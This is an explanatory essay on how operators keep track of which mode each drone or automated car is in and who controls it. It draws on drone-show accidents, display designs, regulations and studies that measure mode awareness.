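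A single cause can affect much of a fleet, but the simple calculation treats each change as a separate event. On May 25, 2026, 89 drones came down during a light show at the Vivid Sydney festival. The show used about 1,000 drones, and six of the fallen drones hit boardwalks and a bridge, according to Cove in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*. The other 83 fell into the harbor. Nobody was hurt, according to *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026), and the organizers canceled the remaining drone shows.

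Skymagic, the company that ran the show, blamed an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency environment", according to City Hub's *Fireworks Replace Drone Displays as Vivid Sydney Cancels Entire Drone Program*. It said the drones could no longer determine their positions accurately enough, which triggered automatic safety responses. The company told LBC that some drones had carried out failsafe landings. If so, those drones changed mode as designed, although landing in the harbor would still have soaked or destroyed them.

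This explanation comes from the company, not from investigators. The ATSB opened an investigation into what it calls collisions with water and the ground, and planned to review video and recorded flight data. Skymagic said only that "some" drones made failsafe landings, so others may have come down differently. There is no evidence that the pilots were wrong about the drones' modes. The case shows how one disturbance can put part of a fleet into a different mode while the rest continues the show.

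Suppose that all 16 vehicles in the fleet always changed modes together, still once every ten minutes on average. The operator would still have an average of 2.8 out-of-date beliefs, but she would be right about all 16 vehicles at once about 68 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent when they change separately. However, she would be wrong about all 16 immediately after a change. She could recover quickly if she realized that the first changed vehicle she saw was a sign to check the others, or if a single alert covered the whole fleet.

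Nobody can check vehicles one by one in a fleet as large as a drone show's. At 15 seconds each, checking 1,000 drones once would take more than four hours, and the Sydney show lasted at most 12 minutes. Pilots have to rely on how the formation looks and on error summaries.

An earlier accident shows that this can work and still not be enough. On July 14, 2023, a pilot launched 500 drones for a show at Melbourne's Docklands. The pilot soon recognized, by eye and from errors on the control station, that many of them were out of position (ATSB, 2025). But the drones automatically began moving toward the show area, and more serious errors followed. ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) reports that more than 400 were lost. An earlier ATSB notice mentions failsafe activations, collisions and drones that left their permitted area.

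The pilot knew that something was wrong before the drones set off, but then needed to know what the swarm would do by itself and how to stop it. The ATSB concluded from the accident that operators should use effective checklists and know all their system's functions and the data it can provide.

The 500 drones at Docklands were all the same model. If interference disturbed the navigation of a mixed fleet of helicopters, fixed-wing drones and ground robots, some might land, others climb and others stop where they were. The operator would also have to remember which rule applied to each vehicle while the errors were still arriving.

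## Displays that show who controls each vehicle

A display could spare the operator from having to remember these rules. Naming each vehicle's mode is not enough, because "return" helps only someone who already knows what that vehicle does when it returns. For each vehicle, the display should answer five questions:

- Who or what is in control now?
- Which functions does each of them control?
- What is the vehicle trying to do?
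- What would change that, and how soon?
- What would the operator's next command do?

People have made mistakes about each of these. The crew of the USS John S. McCain did not know which station was steering, and the Patriot director, if Hawley is right, did not realize that his next order would launch a missile.

### A drone about to turn for home

Suppose the third drone has 34 percent of its charge left, uses two percentage points a minute, and turns for home at 30 percent. Its status row might read like this, turned on its side to fit two moments next to each other:

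| | Two minutes before the turn | Just after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| In control | Software steers, operator has the camera | Software steers, operator has the camera |
| Doing | Searching the north slope | Going home, 900 m to go |
| Next change | Turns for home at 30% charge, in about 2 min | Starts landing at the launch point, in about 100 s |
| Joystick | Takes over the steering | No effect until the operator presses "hold" |
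| Last report | 1 s ago | 1 s ago |

The first line is the same in both columns. A display that showed only "manual" or "auto" would read "auto" throughout, so the operator could not tell that the drone had abandoned its search. The joystick line may matter most to her, because pushing the joystick would have worked a minute earlier but now does nothing.

The row also gives her two minutes' notice, which is enough to send another drone to the north slope. The forecast depends on the software's estimate of power use, though, and a headwind could make the turn happen sooner. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) quote a NASA standard that requires a robot to give its operator a projection of its future state and the uncertainty in that projection. The standard's example is battery power against the distance left to travel. It would therefore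 be better for the row to read "in 1 to 3 minutes" than "in about 2".

### Six designs

Designers have several ways to present this information, and none of them answers all five questions well.

| Design | What it shows well | What it shows poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Text annunciator | The name of the active mode | What the mode does and what would end it |
| Symbol on the map icon | Which vehicle is in which mode, and where | Control that is split between agents |
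| Table of functions by controlling agent | Who has the steering, the camera and so on | Where the vehicle is and what it will do next |
| Timeline | Planned changes and their order | Changes that have no set time, such as a lost link |
| Play panel | The purpose that several vehicles share | A vehicle that has dropped out of the plan |
| Mixed-reality view | Positions, paths and obstacles in three dimensions | The state of each vehicle in a large fleet |

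The second drone has more than one agent in control, so a table showing who controls each function suits it. The table might list the operator for steering, with a note that the software can take over near a branch, and her colleague for the camera. At Nagoya, it would have shown that the first officer controlled the elevators and the autopilot controlled the stabilizer, though the crew might not have looked at it in time.

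The US Air Force Research Laboratory has built timelines and several other displays for people who supervise multiple drones. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarizes four and a half years of this work. In one prototype, each of four vehicles had a colored bar along a time axis, with bars for the missions above. The operator could assign a mission by dragging its bar onto a vehicle's bar, and could send a vehicle back to base for fuel from the same window. Such a timeline could easily show the third drone's turn for home. It could not show a lost link ahead of time, because nobody knows when one will happen, but it could show what the drone would do afterwards.

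Another of the laboratory's designs, L-PRISM, groups vehicles by state. Large shapes represent mission stages, and each vehicle's icon appears inside the shape for its current stage. The display can also mark past and future stages and signal when a vehicle changes stage. It looks much like the state diagrams in formal models of mode confusion, with the vehicles as tokens. If interference sent a third of a fleet home at once, the operator would see the "return" shape fill up instead of having to read every row of a list. The laboratory was still preparing to evaluate L-PRISM in 2013.

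A play is a named plan that sets off a series of automated actions, as in team sports. In the laboratory's FLEX-IT project, an operator could call a play aloud, fly with stick and throttle, or work at levels in between. At one of those levels, the operator uses the stick to bend a line extending from the drone's symbol on the map, which the designers called the "noodle", and the drone then flies along it. The noodle lets the operator answer two of the five questions unusually directly, because she sees the effect of her command before the drone carries it out. IMPACT, a later system from Calhoun, Draper and colleagues at the laboratory, extended plays to mixed teams of air, ground and surface vehicles. The operator picks a play and a place, and the software proposes which vehicles should go and by what routes. The weakness of a play panel is that it describes the play, which may not match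 what each vehicle is doing. If three drones are searching a ridge and one turns for home, "search ridge" no longer describes that drone.

A mixed-reality headset adds computer images to the user's view of the room. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed-reality system for inspecting buildings with a fleet of drones. A miniature city floats in front of the operator and shows where the drones, their routes and the scanned surfaces are. Beside it are a flat map and a text board that lists every drone. When the operator takes over a drone, a yellow mark appears on it in the miniature city and on the flat map, and the text board and control panel change to "Manual". She can therefore check the drone's state in whichever view she is looking at.

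Operators also have to reorient themselves when they move from one vehicle to another. The Air Force laboratory replaced the instant switch between two drones' cameras with a short simulated flight, which rose to about 12,000 feet over the second drone and then dropped into its camera view. People made better decisions about where to point the second camera, even though the flight delayed them by several seconds. But smooth movement can also make operators lose their overview. An early version of FleetScape centered, rotated and enlarged the miniature city around whichever drone the pilot selected, and then followed that drone. Pilots complained that they lost track of the wider mission, so the designers settled for a gentler zoom.

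### Tests of speed and preference

Most evaluations of these displays have measured how well people perform with them or how much they like them, but neither measure shows whether people know who controls each vehicle.

The Air Force laboratory compared simulated missions with and without its four-vehicle timeline. Participants performed better with the timeline on all 12 types of task, and the difference was significant for eight. They also did better on tasks in other windows, and Ruff and Calhoun suggest that the timeline lowered workload and improved situation awareness, leaving more attention for everything else. They may well be right, but the study measured response times and accuracy, so on tasks that did not depend on a drone's mode, an operator who worked faster with a wrong idea of the mode would have counted as an improvement. Some of the gain may also have come from having the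 controls in one place, because without the timeline participants had to complete the same steps in several windows, mostly through symbols on the map.

People do not always perform better with the display they prefer. When the laboratory compared horizontal and vertical timelines, most people preferred the horizontal version but were not significantly faster or more accurate with it. In another comparison, people preferred a timeline that slid past a fixed line marking the present to a fixed timeline with a moving line. They also answered questions better with the sliding timeline, especially questions about planning.

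The evidence for FLEX-IT is mainly the opinions of nineteen drone operators, who saw storyboards and a demonstration and gave favorable ratings and comments. In a small experiment that followed, people usually took less than a minute to draw a path with the noodle. Compared with the estimated time needed to fly the same paths by hand, this would save about 90 percent of the operator's attention. The operator could use the saved time to check other drones, but nobody tested whether people did.

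One series of experiments at the laboratory comes closer to measuring mode awareness. Participants first assigned new tasks to drones and then rerouted the drones to carry them out, and the researchers set the level of automation for each step separately. People finished both steps faster when the two levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. In a busier version, similar levels helped with several tasks. Ruff and Calhoun treat this as evidence of mode errors, but the results could also reflect the effort of switching between two ways of working, even for someone who knows which one applies. The researchers inferred the errors from performance without asking people what they believed.

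If the laboratory's explanation is right, designers have a reason to reduce the number of combinations before trying to display them better. Another experiment suggests that operators may add combinations when they can choose the level of automation. Highly extraverted participants tended to choose a level at which the image-analysis software acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted participants tended to choose one at which it waited for their consent. Two operators could therefore leave identical stations at different levels, and anyone who took over would need to see whether the software would act without a response.

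### What the FleetScape pilots knew

Xu and colleagues directly asked six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, about the state of the simulated drones they were supervising. Each pilot supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones in varying order, with seven minutes per fleet to inspect as much as possible of five buildings, which had 532 inspection points between them. Three times in each run, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked about the progress of the inspection. They also asked how many drones were no longer flying automatically, why each had left automatic flight, and how many more were likely to do so within a minute. A drone could have left automatic flight because it had lost its GPS signal, come close to a collision or gone home, or because the pilot had taken over.

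| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many have stopped flying automatically (score out of 1) | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Why each one stopped | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| How many more will stop within a minute | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Average score on the progress of the inspection | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (scale of 1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

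Pilots knew much less about their drones with 10 than with 5, but only slightly less about the inspection. Multiplying the last row by the number of drones gives about 198 points for the smallest fleet, 382 for the middle one and 482 for the largest. Someone choosing a fleet size by output alone would therefore pick the largest, even though the pilots knew much less about their drones than they did with five.

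The pilots seem to have been aware of this. One said that he would be comfortable with five drones in the real world, that ten would be "pushing it", and that he would fly 15 only in a simulator. With 15, several pilots stopped trying to improve the drones' routes and dealt only with problems. One took manual control only when the autopilot could not solve a problem. This is a sensible way to run a large fleet, but the operator then depends on the system to detect every problem.

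These scores come closest to testing mode awareness among the displays described here, but they have limits. Only six pilots took part, and their scores varied widely with 15 drones. GPS failures became more frequent as the fleet grew, so the questions became harder along with the job. Xu and colleagues did not compare FleetScape with another display, so the scores show how awareness changed with fleet size but not whether FleetScape helped. Their conclusion that the system clarifies changes of control rests on what pilots said in interviews and how they used it. Xu and colleagues did not ask pilots what would happen if they touched the controls.

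### More indicators, more clutter

With five entries per vehicle, the status row needs 80 entries for a fleet of 16, and the operator may overlook the one that matters. FleetScape shows that crowded displays cause problems for pilots. One pilot switched off the cloud of scanned points because it cluttered the view. Another confused the scanned points with the inspection points and became unsure what the drones were doing. When the miniature city got too dense, pilots used the flat map instead.

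FleetScape draws full details only for the selected drone, reduces the others to simple markers, and removes drones outside the area in focus. It shows a drone's progress along a route drawn by the pilot only while that drone is selected. When the drone finishes the route, it automatically returns to inspecting the nearest surface. Because the display hides the progress of unselected drones, a pilot busy with another drone could easily miss this change from the drawn route to autonomous inspection.

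Xu and colleagues recommend showing summaries for large fleets, with details on request, and putting the most urgent combinations of problems first, such as a low battery together with a lost GPS signal. Pilots asked to be able to monitor and command drones in groups. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) are warier of summaries. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, they advise designers to organize data so that the overall picture and the details are visible together, without leaving any data out, which is easier for three drones than for 16.

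A compromise would be to always show who controls each vehicle and when control is next due to change, and to sort the list by the time of that change. A vehicle's full row would open when the operator selected it or when a change was less than a minute away. A drone due to change control at low battery would move up the list as its battery ran down. The operator would still need an alert for sudden changes, and the reordering would make a particular drone harder to find. The design would need testing to see whether the benefit outweighs that drawback.

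### When the display is wrong

A more serious objection is that the display may be wrong. Suppose the operator orders the first drone to hold, and her screen changes to "hold" when she presses the button. If the order never reaches the drone, it keeps flying its route, and the display has given her a false belief she would not otherwise have had.

The display should show the operator's order separately from the drone's answer, for example as "Hold sent 12:04:10, last report: following route, 12:04:05". If the drone doesn't answer within a few seconds, the display could mark its mode as unknown. A line reading "abort not acknowledged, no longer sending" would have helped the operator of the Stalker XE, who believed that the ground station was still sending "abort". If the ground station calculates what a drone should be doing while its link is down, the screen should clearly label the result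 as a prediction.

Separating the two does not help when the vehicle's software has the wrong state. Watchkeeper's computer registered a touchdown in midair, and the Husky robot's software recorded the robot as planning while it was driving. Each would have promptly reported the wrong state. Jalaeian and colleagues argue that a display must reveal such mismatches even though the automation cannot detect them, and that it should do so by showing the automation's output next to other evidence. "Landed" beside a height of 15 feet, or "planning" beside a speed of half a meter per second, would give an attentive operator a reason to doubt the label. The evidence has to come from a different source than the label does. If the altimeter that misled the computer also supplied the height on the screen, the label and the height would agree and both be wrong.

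FleetScape's simulator included a mild version of this problem. During GPS failures, the system was designed to place the miniature drone slightly out of position. Pilots used the miniature to get roughly to the right place and relied on the camera for precision. But they had been warned of the failure and had the camera as a second source to check.

### Advice to designers

Three recent publications give advice on showing modes and control. Jalaeian and colleagues drew up 14 rules of thumb from a review of 120 articles and revised them twice, after eight and then 13 practitioners had used them to judge real designs. Under the rule on modes, a display should always show the current mode and should convey how the system works in it, what its goals are, and what would make it switch. Under a companion rule, users should be able to predict reasonably well what the automation will do next. Together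 these cover most of the five questions, but the rule on modes is about the machine, so it leaves out which of several people is in control. Jalaeian and colleagues say the rules still need testing in practice. The practitioners commented on how clear and usable the rules were, which doesn't show whether displays that follow them prevent errors.

Grubert, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control*, propose that a mixed-reality display should show who the active operator is, which robots or tasks that person controls, which approvals are pending, and how others can override. They also propose that it should distinguish a robot that is acting on its own from one that is waiting for approval, staying within a limit that a person has set, or holding back because it is uncertain, and that it should show how a new command would affect the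 robot's plan.

Grubert and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps nurses lift a patient's leg. Doctors, trainees and relatives may all be talking in the room, and the robot has to take orders from only some of them. The drone operator and her colleague have a simpler form of the same problem. Grubert and colleagues propose that making control visible can reduce mode confusion, which is plausible, but they report no experiment. They acknowledge that an ordinary screen can show control modes, and that mixed reality helps most when the information is tied to a place, such as a robot's path. They warn against turning the workspace into a dense planning display.

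Mavridou and colleagues collected 361 existing requirements for teams of humans and robots from 14 standards, reports and articles. They sorted these into 21 groups, then tested the groups on 448 requirements from 19 other sources.

| Subject of the requirement | First set (361) | Second set (448) |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the robot's status | 35 | 40 |
| Giving notice of mode changes | 10 | 6 |
| Making clear who does what | 13 | 16 |
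| Letting a human override or shut down the robot | 11 | 4 |

Mode changes account for fewer than 3 percent of the requirements in either set. None of the 61 aerospace requirements in the second set mentions them, and only one concerns who does what. The wording of the requirements is more informative than these counts, which depend on which documents the researchers chose, and a single well-written requirement can be enough. The NASA standard requires a robot to notify its operator of mode changes in "safety-critical operations". A drone that gives up its search might not qualify, because the danger is to the missing hiker rather than the drone. A design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) comes closer to the first two of the five questions, because it requires a system to indicate whether the human or the machine is expected to perform an operation at a given time.

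Mavridou and colleagues also report that their groups do not fully cover the need to anticipate a change of authority. The status row's line for the next change corresponds to this need.

### What the rules require

The most specific binding rule on mode displays is Section 25.1329 of the US aviation regulations, which the FAA rewrote in 2006. It covers autopilots, autothrottles and flight directors on large transport airplanes. Manufacturers must design the controls and indications to minimize confusion about how the system behaves. They must also show the current mode, any armed modes, and changes from one mode to another, including those the system makes by itself. The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication, because it shows what someone requested, which may not be what the system is doing. The false "hold" on the drone operator's screen had the same problem.

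The same regulations require warnings and cautions to reach the crew through at least two senses, according to a passage that Mavridou and colleagues quote. Neither provision requires a display to show what would trigger the next change or what a pilot's next input would do. An airliner can also show every mode correctly and still surprise its crew; on Asiana 214, the display did change to "hold".

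The main document for American military weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The January 2023 version requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that gives them feedback on the system's status, along with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It does not require a mode display, and it does not apply to unarmed vehicles, such as drones that only search.

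Small civilian drones have no equivalent of the airliner rule. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would govern routine flights beyond the operator's sight, but it was not yet in force in early December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on December 3 that the final text had been under White House review since July 10 and that the FAA had until December 7 to issue it. The Federal Register describes the August 2025 proposal as "performance-based", meaning that it sets the required result and leaves the design to the manufacturer. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the flights would stay at or below 400 feet and start from designated sites with controlled access.

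The proposal would change what a display has to show, regardless of what it ends up requiring of displays. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), summarizing public comments on the proposal, explains that flight coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of flying the drones directly. Many operators objected that this would remove human intervention as a last safeguard. It would also remove the most familiar kind of mode error, in which someone moves a joystick that has no effect. But a coordinator would still have to know what "hold" or "return" means for each type of drone in the fleet. If the display misled her about that, she could not take manual control to correct the problem.

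## Measuring whether operators know the mode and who is in control

A coordinator can complete her mission while misunderstanding what "hold" means, so a test that measures only results would miss her mistake. Researchers have to compare what she believes with what the vehicle is doing, but few have done so. *A systematic review of mode awareness measurements for automated driving* started from 218 articles and kept only 23 that specifically evaluated mode awareness. None of the tools in those 23 articles could measure mode awareness, mode confusion and mode errors at the same time.

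### Six methods

Suppose the third drone has turned for home and the operator still thinks it is searching. Six methods might reveal this.

| Method | Procedure | What it might record here | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing the simulation (SAGAT) | Stop without warning, blank the screens, ask questions, and check the answers against the simulator's record | She answers "searching" | Whether a glance at the screen would have corrected her |
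| Timed questions (SPAM) | Ask while the mission runs and the screens stay on, and time the answer | She answers "returning" after several seconds | That she was wrong until the question came |
| Eye-tracking | Record whether and when she looks at a drone's status after it changes | She has not looked at the third drone | Whether she understands what she looks at |
| Logs of wrong-mode commands | Search the record for commands that do not suit the mode | She pushes the joystick and nothing happens | False beliefs that she does not act on |
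| Staged surprise | Create a situation that she can handle only if she knows the mode | She sends no other drone to the north slope | Why she failed to act |
| Self-rating | Ask her how well she kept track of the modes | She gives herself a high score | Mistakes she is unaware of |

The engineer Mica Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Her definition of situation awareness, quoted in *Buzz Buzz* (2026), is perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Freezing a simulation to question the operator can catch a false belief before it does any harm. In a simulator, it would have caught Degani's during his ten miles with the forgotten cruise control. But the pause makes the simulation less realistic, and nobody can freeze a real flight. SAGAT also partly tests memory, so an operator with 16 vehicles,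 who may sensibly look up the modes on the screen when she needs them instead of memorizing them, would score badly.

SPAM, the Situation Present Assessment Method, avoids both problems. The experimenter first asks whether the operator is ready, then asks the question. A long wait before she accepts suggests a high workload, and a long wait before she answers suggests that she did not know the answer or where to find it. However, the question may prompt her to check the display and correct the belief that the experimenter wanted to measure. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Wilson and colleagues that suggests this risk is real. Tesla drivers who wrongly believed that the car was steering itself often realized their mistake only when a researcher prompted them or the car did something unexpected. An eye tracker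 would show whether the operator looked at the drone's status before answering.

Participants also learn from either kind of question that modes matter, so after the first pause they may check the modes more often than they would on a real mission. Researchers could measure this effect by comparing their gaze and commands with those of a second group that gets no questions.

Self-rating is the easiest method to use, but the weakest. *Test and Evaluation Methods for Human-Machine Interfaces of Automated Vehicles* (Kurpiers et al., 2020) advises against using it as an indicator of mode awareness, because people cannot detect their own misconceptions. Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* reports a simulator study in which people using automated driving overestimated their situation awareness and recognized hazards more slowly than people driving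 manually.

Robot experiments often combine self-ratings with logs but don't measure which mode the operator believes is active. Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, analyzed data from 14 people who searched a mock disaster site with one robot. When the screen showed scores for signs of human activity, radiation and sensor noise, participants changed the robot's level of autonomy sooner after the situation changed, and they trusted their own understanding of the situation more. The researchers did not ask them which level was active. Confusion was perhaps unlikely, since only the participant could change the level, but a quick response to radiation is little evidence of whether the participant knew the mode.

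A staged surprise tests whether the operator copes, which is what matters most. It works properly only once per participant, because someone who has met one failure will watch for the next. Each person therefore provides only one observation, so small studies give imprecise estimates. If 8 of 20 participants fail, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 64 percent.

### Questions for a fleet

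A test needs a question about each of the three parts of mode awareness, and another about who is in control.

| Subject | Sample question | A wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Current mode | "Is drone 3 searching, returning, holding or under manual control?" | She missed or misread a change |
| Next behavior | "If nobody sends a command, what will drone 3 do in the next minute?" | She knows the label but not how the mode works |
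| Next transition | "What could make drone 3 stop searching by itself, and how close is it to that?" | She does not know the trigger, or has not checked it |
| Control | "Who or what is steering drone 2, and who has its camera?" | She has lost track of authority |

The control question covers each function separately because one agent may control the steering while another controls the camera. In *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding of driving control*, Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues likewise examined drivers' understanding of speed and distance control, steering control, and whether they had to keep their hands on the wheel.

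Every question should allow "I don't know", and the operator should say how confident she is in her answer. An operator who knows she has lost track of a drone can look at the screen before she touches the joystick, but one who is confidently wrong has no reason to look. A test that scores both answers as errors would not distinguish the confident mistake, which is more dangerous, from the admission of not knowing.

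### The base-rate trap

Suppose the drones fly autonomously 90 percent of the time, and an experimenter asks 100 times, at random moments, whether a drone is autonomous or manual. An operator who always answers "autonomous" without looking gets 90 percent right.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of correct answers. *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share that would be correct by chance, given how often each mode occurs and how often the operator names it. This operator says "autonomous" every time, so

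*p*<sub>e</sub> = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

κ = (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0.

Now take a second operator who does try to keep track, and who also gets 90 answers right.

| | Always says "autonomous" | Tries to keep track |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the drone is autonomous | 90 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| Correct when the drone is manual | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Share correct | 90% | 90% |
| Expected by chance | 90% | 77.2% |
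| Kappa | 0 | 0.56 |

Kappa separates the two, but it treats all mistakes alike. If the operator thinks the software is flying a drone that is under manual control, nobody may be flying it, which is usually worse than the reverse. Researchers should therefore publish the full count of answers for each mode along with kappa.

Asking at random times can also hide differences in how quickly operators notice a mode change. Suppose a drone changes mode exactly every ten minutes, and one operator takes 30 seconds to notice each change while another takes five. At a random moment, the first has a 95 percent chance of being right about the mode and the second has a 99 percent chance, a difference that a short test could easily miss. If the experimenter instead asks ten seconds after each change, only the second operator will be right. Transitions are also when confusion is most likely, according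 to a 2019 simulator study by Feldhütter and colleagues that Novakazi (2025) cites in *Perception’s Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving*.

Most questions should therefore come just after transitions. The experimenter can add others at quiet moments and about vehicles that have stayed in the same mode, so that participants do not learn that a question means something has changed. The experimenter should score the two sets separately, because answers given just after transitions do not show how much of a mission an operator spends with a false belief.

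### Drivers who move between levels

Researchers have studied mode awareness most directly in partly automated cars. The industry's standard classification includes two levels that can feel the same to the driver. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver may do other things until the car signals them to take over.

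Feldhütter, Segler and Bengler (2018), in *Does Shifting Between Conditionally and Partially Automated Driving Lead to a Loss...*, compared driving that alternated between Level 3 (conditional automation) and Level 2 (partial automation) with driving at Level 2 only. According to a summary by Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, drivers who alternated lost mode awareness and made more mode errors. A display that adapted to the situation did not measurably help.

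Kurpiers and colleagues designed a test of whether drivers know the mode. Participants first answer questions about what each system can do, what the driver must do, and how to read the display. They then drive in a simulator manually, at Level 2, at Level 3, and at Level 2 again, with each automated stretch lasting about eight to ten minutes. An eye tracker measures how much of the time they look at the road and other relevant areas. A driver who knows the mode should watch the road as closely in both Level 2 stretches as in manual driving. Just before the end of the drive, the car fails to follow a curve and gives no warning. Afterward, participants answer more questions about the systems, their trust in them, and the failure.

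In a 2019 study by Feldhütter and colleagues with a similar design, drivers looked at the center of the road 89 percent of the time in manual driving, 51 percent in the first Level 2 stretch and 18 percent in the second. Only 16 percent of drivers intervened before the car began to leave its lane, and 29 percent had not intervened by the time it was completely outside the lane. Kurpiers and colleagues interpret the gaze figures as evidence of a typical deficit in mode awareness, made worse by the Level 3 stretch between the two Level 2 stretches.

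Another experiment makes that reading less certain. Boos, Feldhütter and colleagues (2020), in *Mode errors and intentional violations in visual monitoring*, tracked the eyes of 30 people during an hour in a simulator. The participants also neglected monitoring at Level 2, increasingly so the longer the system worked reliably. But in interviews afterwards, more than half knew that the car had been at Level 2 and that they should have been watching, which suggests that what looked like mode confusion from their gaze was a deliberate choice. Some of the drop from 51 to 18 percent may therefore reflect growing trust or boredom. The 2018 comparison is better evidence that switching itself does harm, because it included driving without Level 3.

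Looking less can also be appropriate. In the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers looked at the speedometer later in automated driving than in manual driving, presumably because they no longer controlled the speed. A drone operator who rarely looks at a drone on a safe route may likewise be dividing her attention well. Researchers therefore need a gaze baseline for each mode before they can treat where an operator looks as evidence of a mistake.

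In *Engagement in Non-Driving Related Tasks as a Non-Intrusive Measure for Mode Awareness*, Forster, Geisel and colleagues (2020) tested a way to measure mode awareness without asking drivers questions. They gave 49 BMW employees a tablet task, picking out large circles among small ones, and counted taps in the 20 seconds after each change of automation level. Between the first and last of five rounds, the average rose from about 0.5 to 1.4 taps at Level 3 and from 0.06 to 0.5 at Level 2. Drivers as a group therefore distinguished the levels. However, their tapping at Level 2 increased with experience, although earlier results cited in the paper had shown that drivers understood their role well at both levels. The instructions allowed participants to use the tablet whenever the automation was on, so a tap at Level 2 was not clearly a mistake. There were also too few taps to tell what any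 one driver believed.

Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson took 16 drivers onto a highway in Gothenburg. A hidden driver in the back seat took over whenever the car was supposedly at Level 3. The researchers filmed the participants, had them think aloud, and interviewed them afterwards.

| What the researchers observed | Times | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel at Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Hands on the wheel at Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
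| Attempt to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 4 in the text, 15 in the table |
| Level 2 switched off by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Unsure of the mode after the car asked them to take over | 3 | 3 |

Most of these observations do not show that drivers were wrong about the current mode. Drivers are allowed to keep their hands on the wheel at Level 3, and doing so may be a habit. In two of the 11 hands-off cases, the drivers' hands hovered near the wheel, as if they were testing the car. A log would record the 19 attempts to start Level 3 as wrong-mode commands, but the researchers attribute them to trial and error by people who had not understood that the car had to offer Level 3 first. Drivers who do not know this condition for a transition may still know the current mode.

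The last row is the clearest evidence of mode confusion, and it relies on what the drivers said. Two of the three had expected the car to return to Level 2, but it returned to manual driving. All three cases occurred the first time the car asked the driver to take over, so averaging over all takeover requests would have understated the problem for drivers facing their first one. Thinking aloud may also have affected the results, since Kurpiers and colleagues warn that asking people to voice every thought can change those thoughts.

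What participants learn beforehand also matters. A report published by VDA, the German car industry association, found that letting drivers take their hands off the wheel at Level 2 did not increase mode confusion if they had been told about their role and how the system worked. Kim and colleagues also briefed their drivers, but five still took their hands off the wheel when they should not have. Kurpiers and colleagues recommend thorough instruction for experiments that compare ways of improving mode awareness, but not for tests that decide whether a system is safe enough to approve. Buyers may get much less instruction than participants.

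Behavior can also mislead in the other direction. Plum and Shi (2025) point out in *Raising Awareness for Confusion* that a driver with a false belief may do the right thing by luck or because the display prompts them to. They found no standard measure of mode awareness and recommend combining several measures. In April 2026, they were still working on a systematic review of how researchers define and measure mode awareness. Kurpiers and colleagues' test combines several measures, but they acknowledge that nobody has validated it, partly because there is no accepted measure to compare it with.

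### A test with several vehicles

A sound study of fleets would record the following.

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Each vehicle's mode, and who controls each function, second by second | Provides the correct answers |
| What the display showed, and when | Separates a wrong or late display from one that the operator missed |
| The cause of each transition | Compares the operator's own commands with those of software, colleagues and lost links |
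| Answers, confidence and response times | Separates false beliefs from guesses and admitted ignorance |
| Where the operator looked before and after each transition | Separates missed changes from misunderstood ones |
| Every command, including those with no effect | Shows which false beliefs led to mode errors |
| Mission results and workload | Shows what the operator gave up to keep track of the modes |

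The first row should not come only from the vehicles' own software. The Husky robot's software recorded that the robot was planning while it was driving, so an operator who correctly said "driving" would have lost a point. When the link is lost, the operator can only predict the mode, so her prediction needs a separate score.

Participants could supervise fleets of three, eight and 16 vehicles, with a single vehicle type in some runs and mixed types in others. Each vehicle should change mode equally often whatever the fleet size. Otherwise, larger fleets would be harder both because they have more vehicles and because each vehicle changes mode more often. The FleetScape experiment had a similar problem because GPS failures became more frequent as the fleet grew. Asking four questions about each of 16 vehicles would mean 64 questions, far too many for one pause, so the experimenter might ask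 about three vehicles at a time.

If eight vehicles each change mode every ten minutes, there are about 48 transitions an hour. The experimenter could freeze the simulation after 12 of them, waiting five seconds after four of the transitions, 20 seconds after another four and 60 seconds after the rest. With 30 participants, that gives 120 pauses per delay, enough for a rough estimate of how long false beliefs last. The analysis would have to account for repeated answers from the same person, which provide less information than the same number of answers from different people.

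The researchers would also have to decide when to test participants' general knowledge of the modes. A test before the mission measures what they knew at the start, but they may also learn from it or realize what to watch for. In the 747 simulator study that Mumaw outlined, pilots took such a test only after the flight. In a fleet study, half the participants could take it before the mission and half after, which would show whether the early test changed their behavior.

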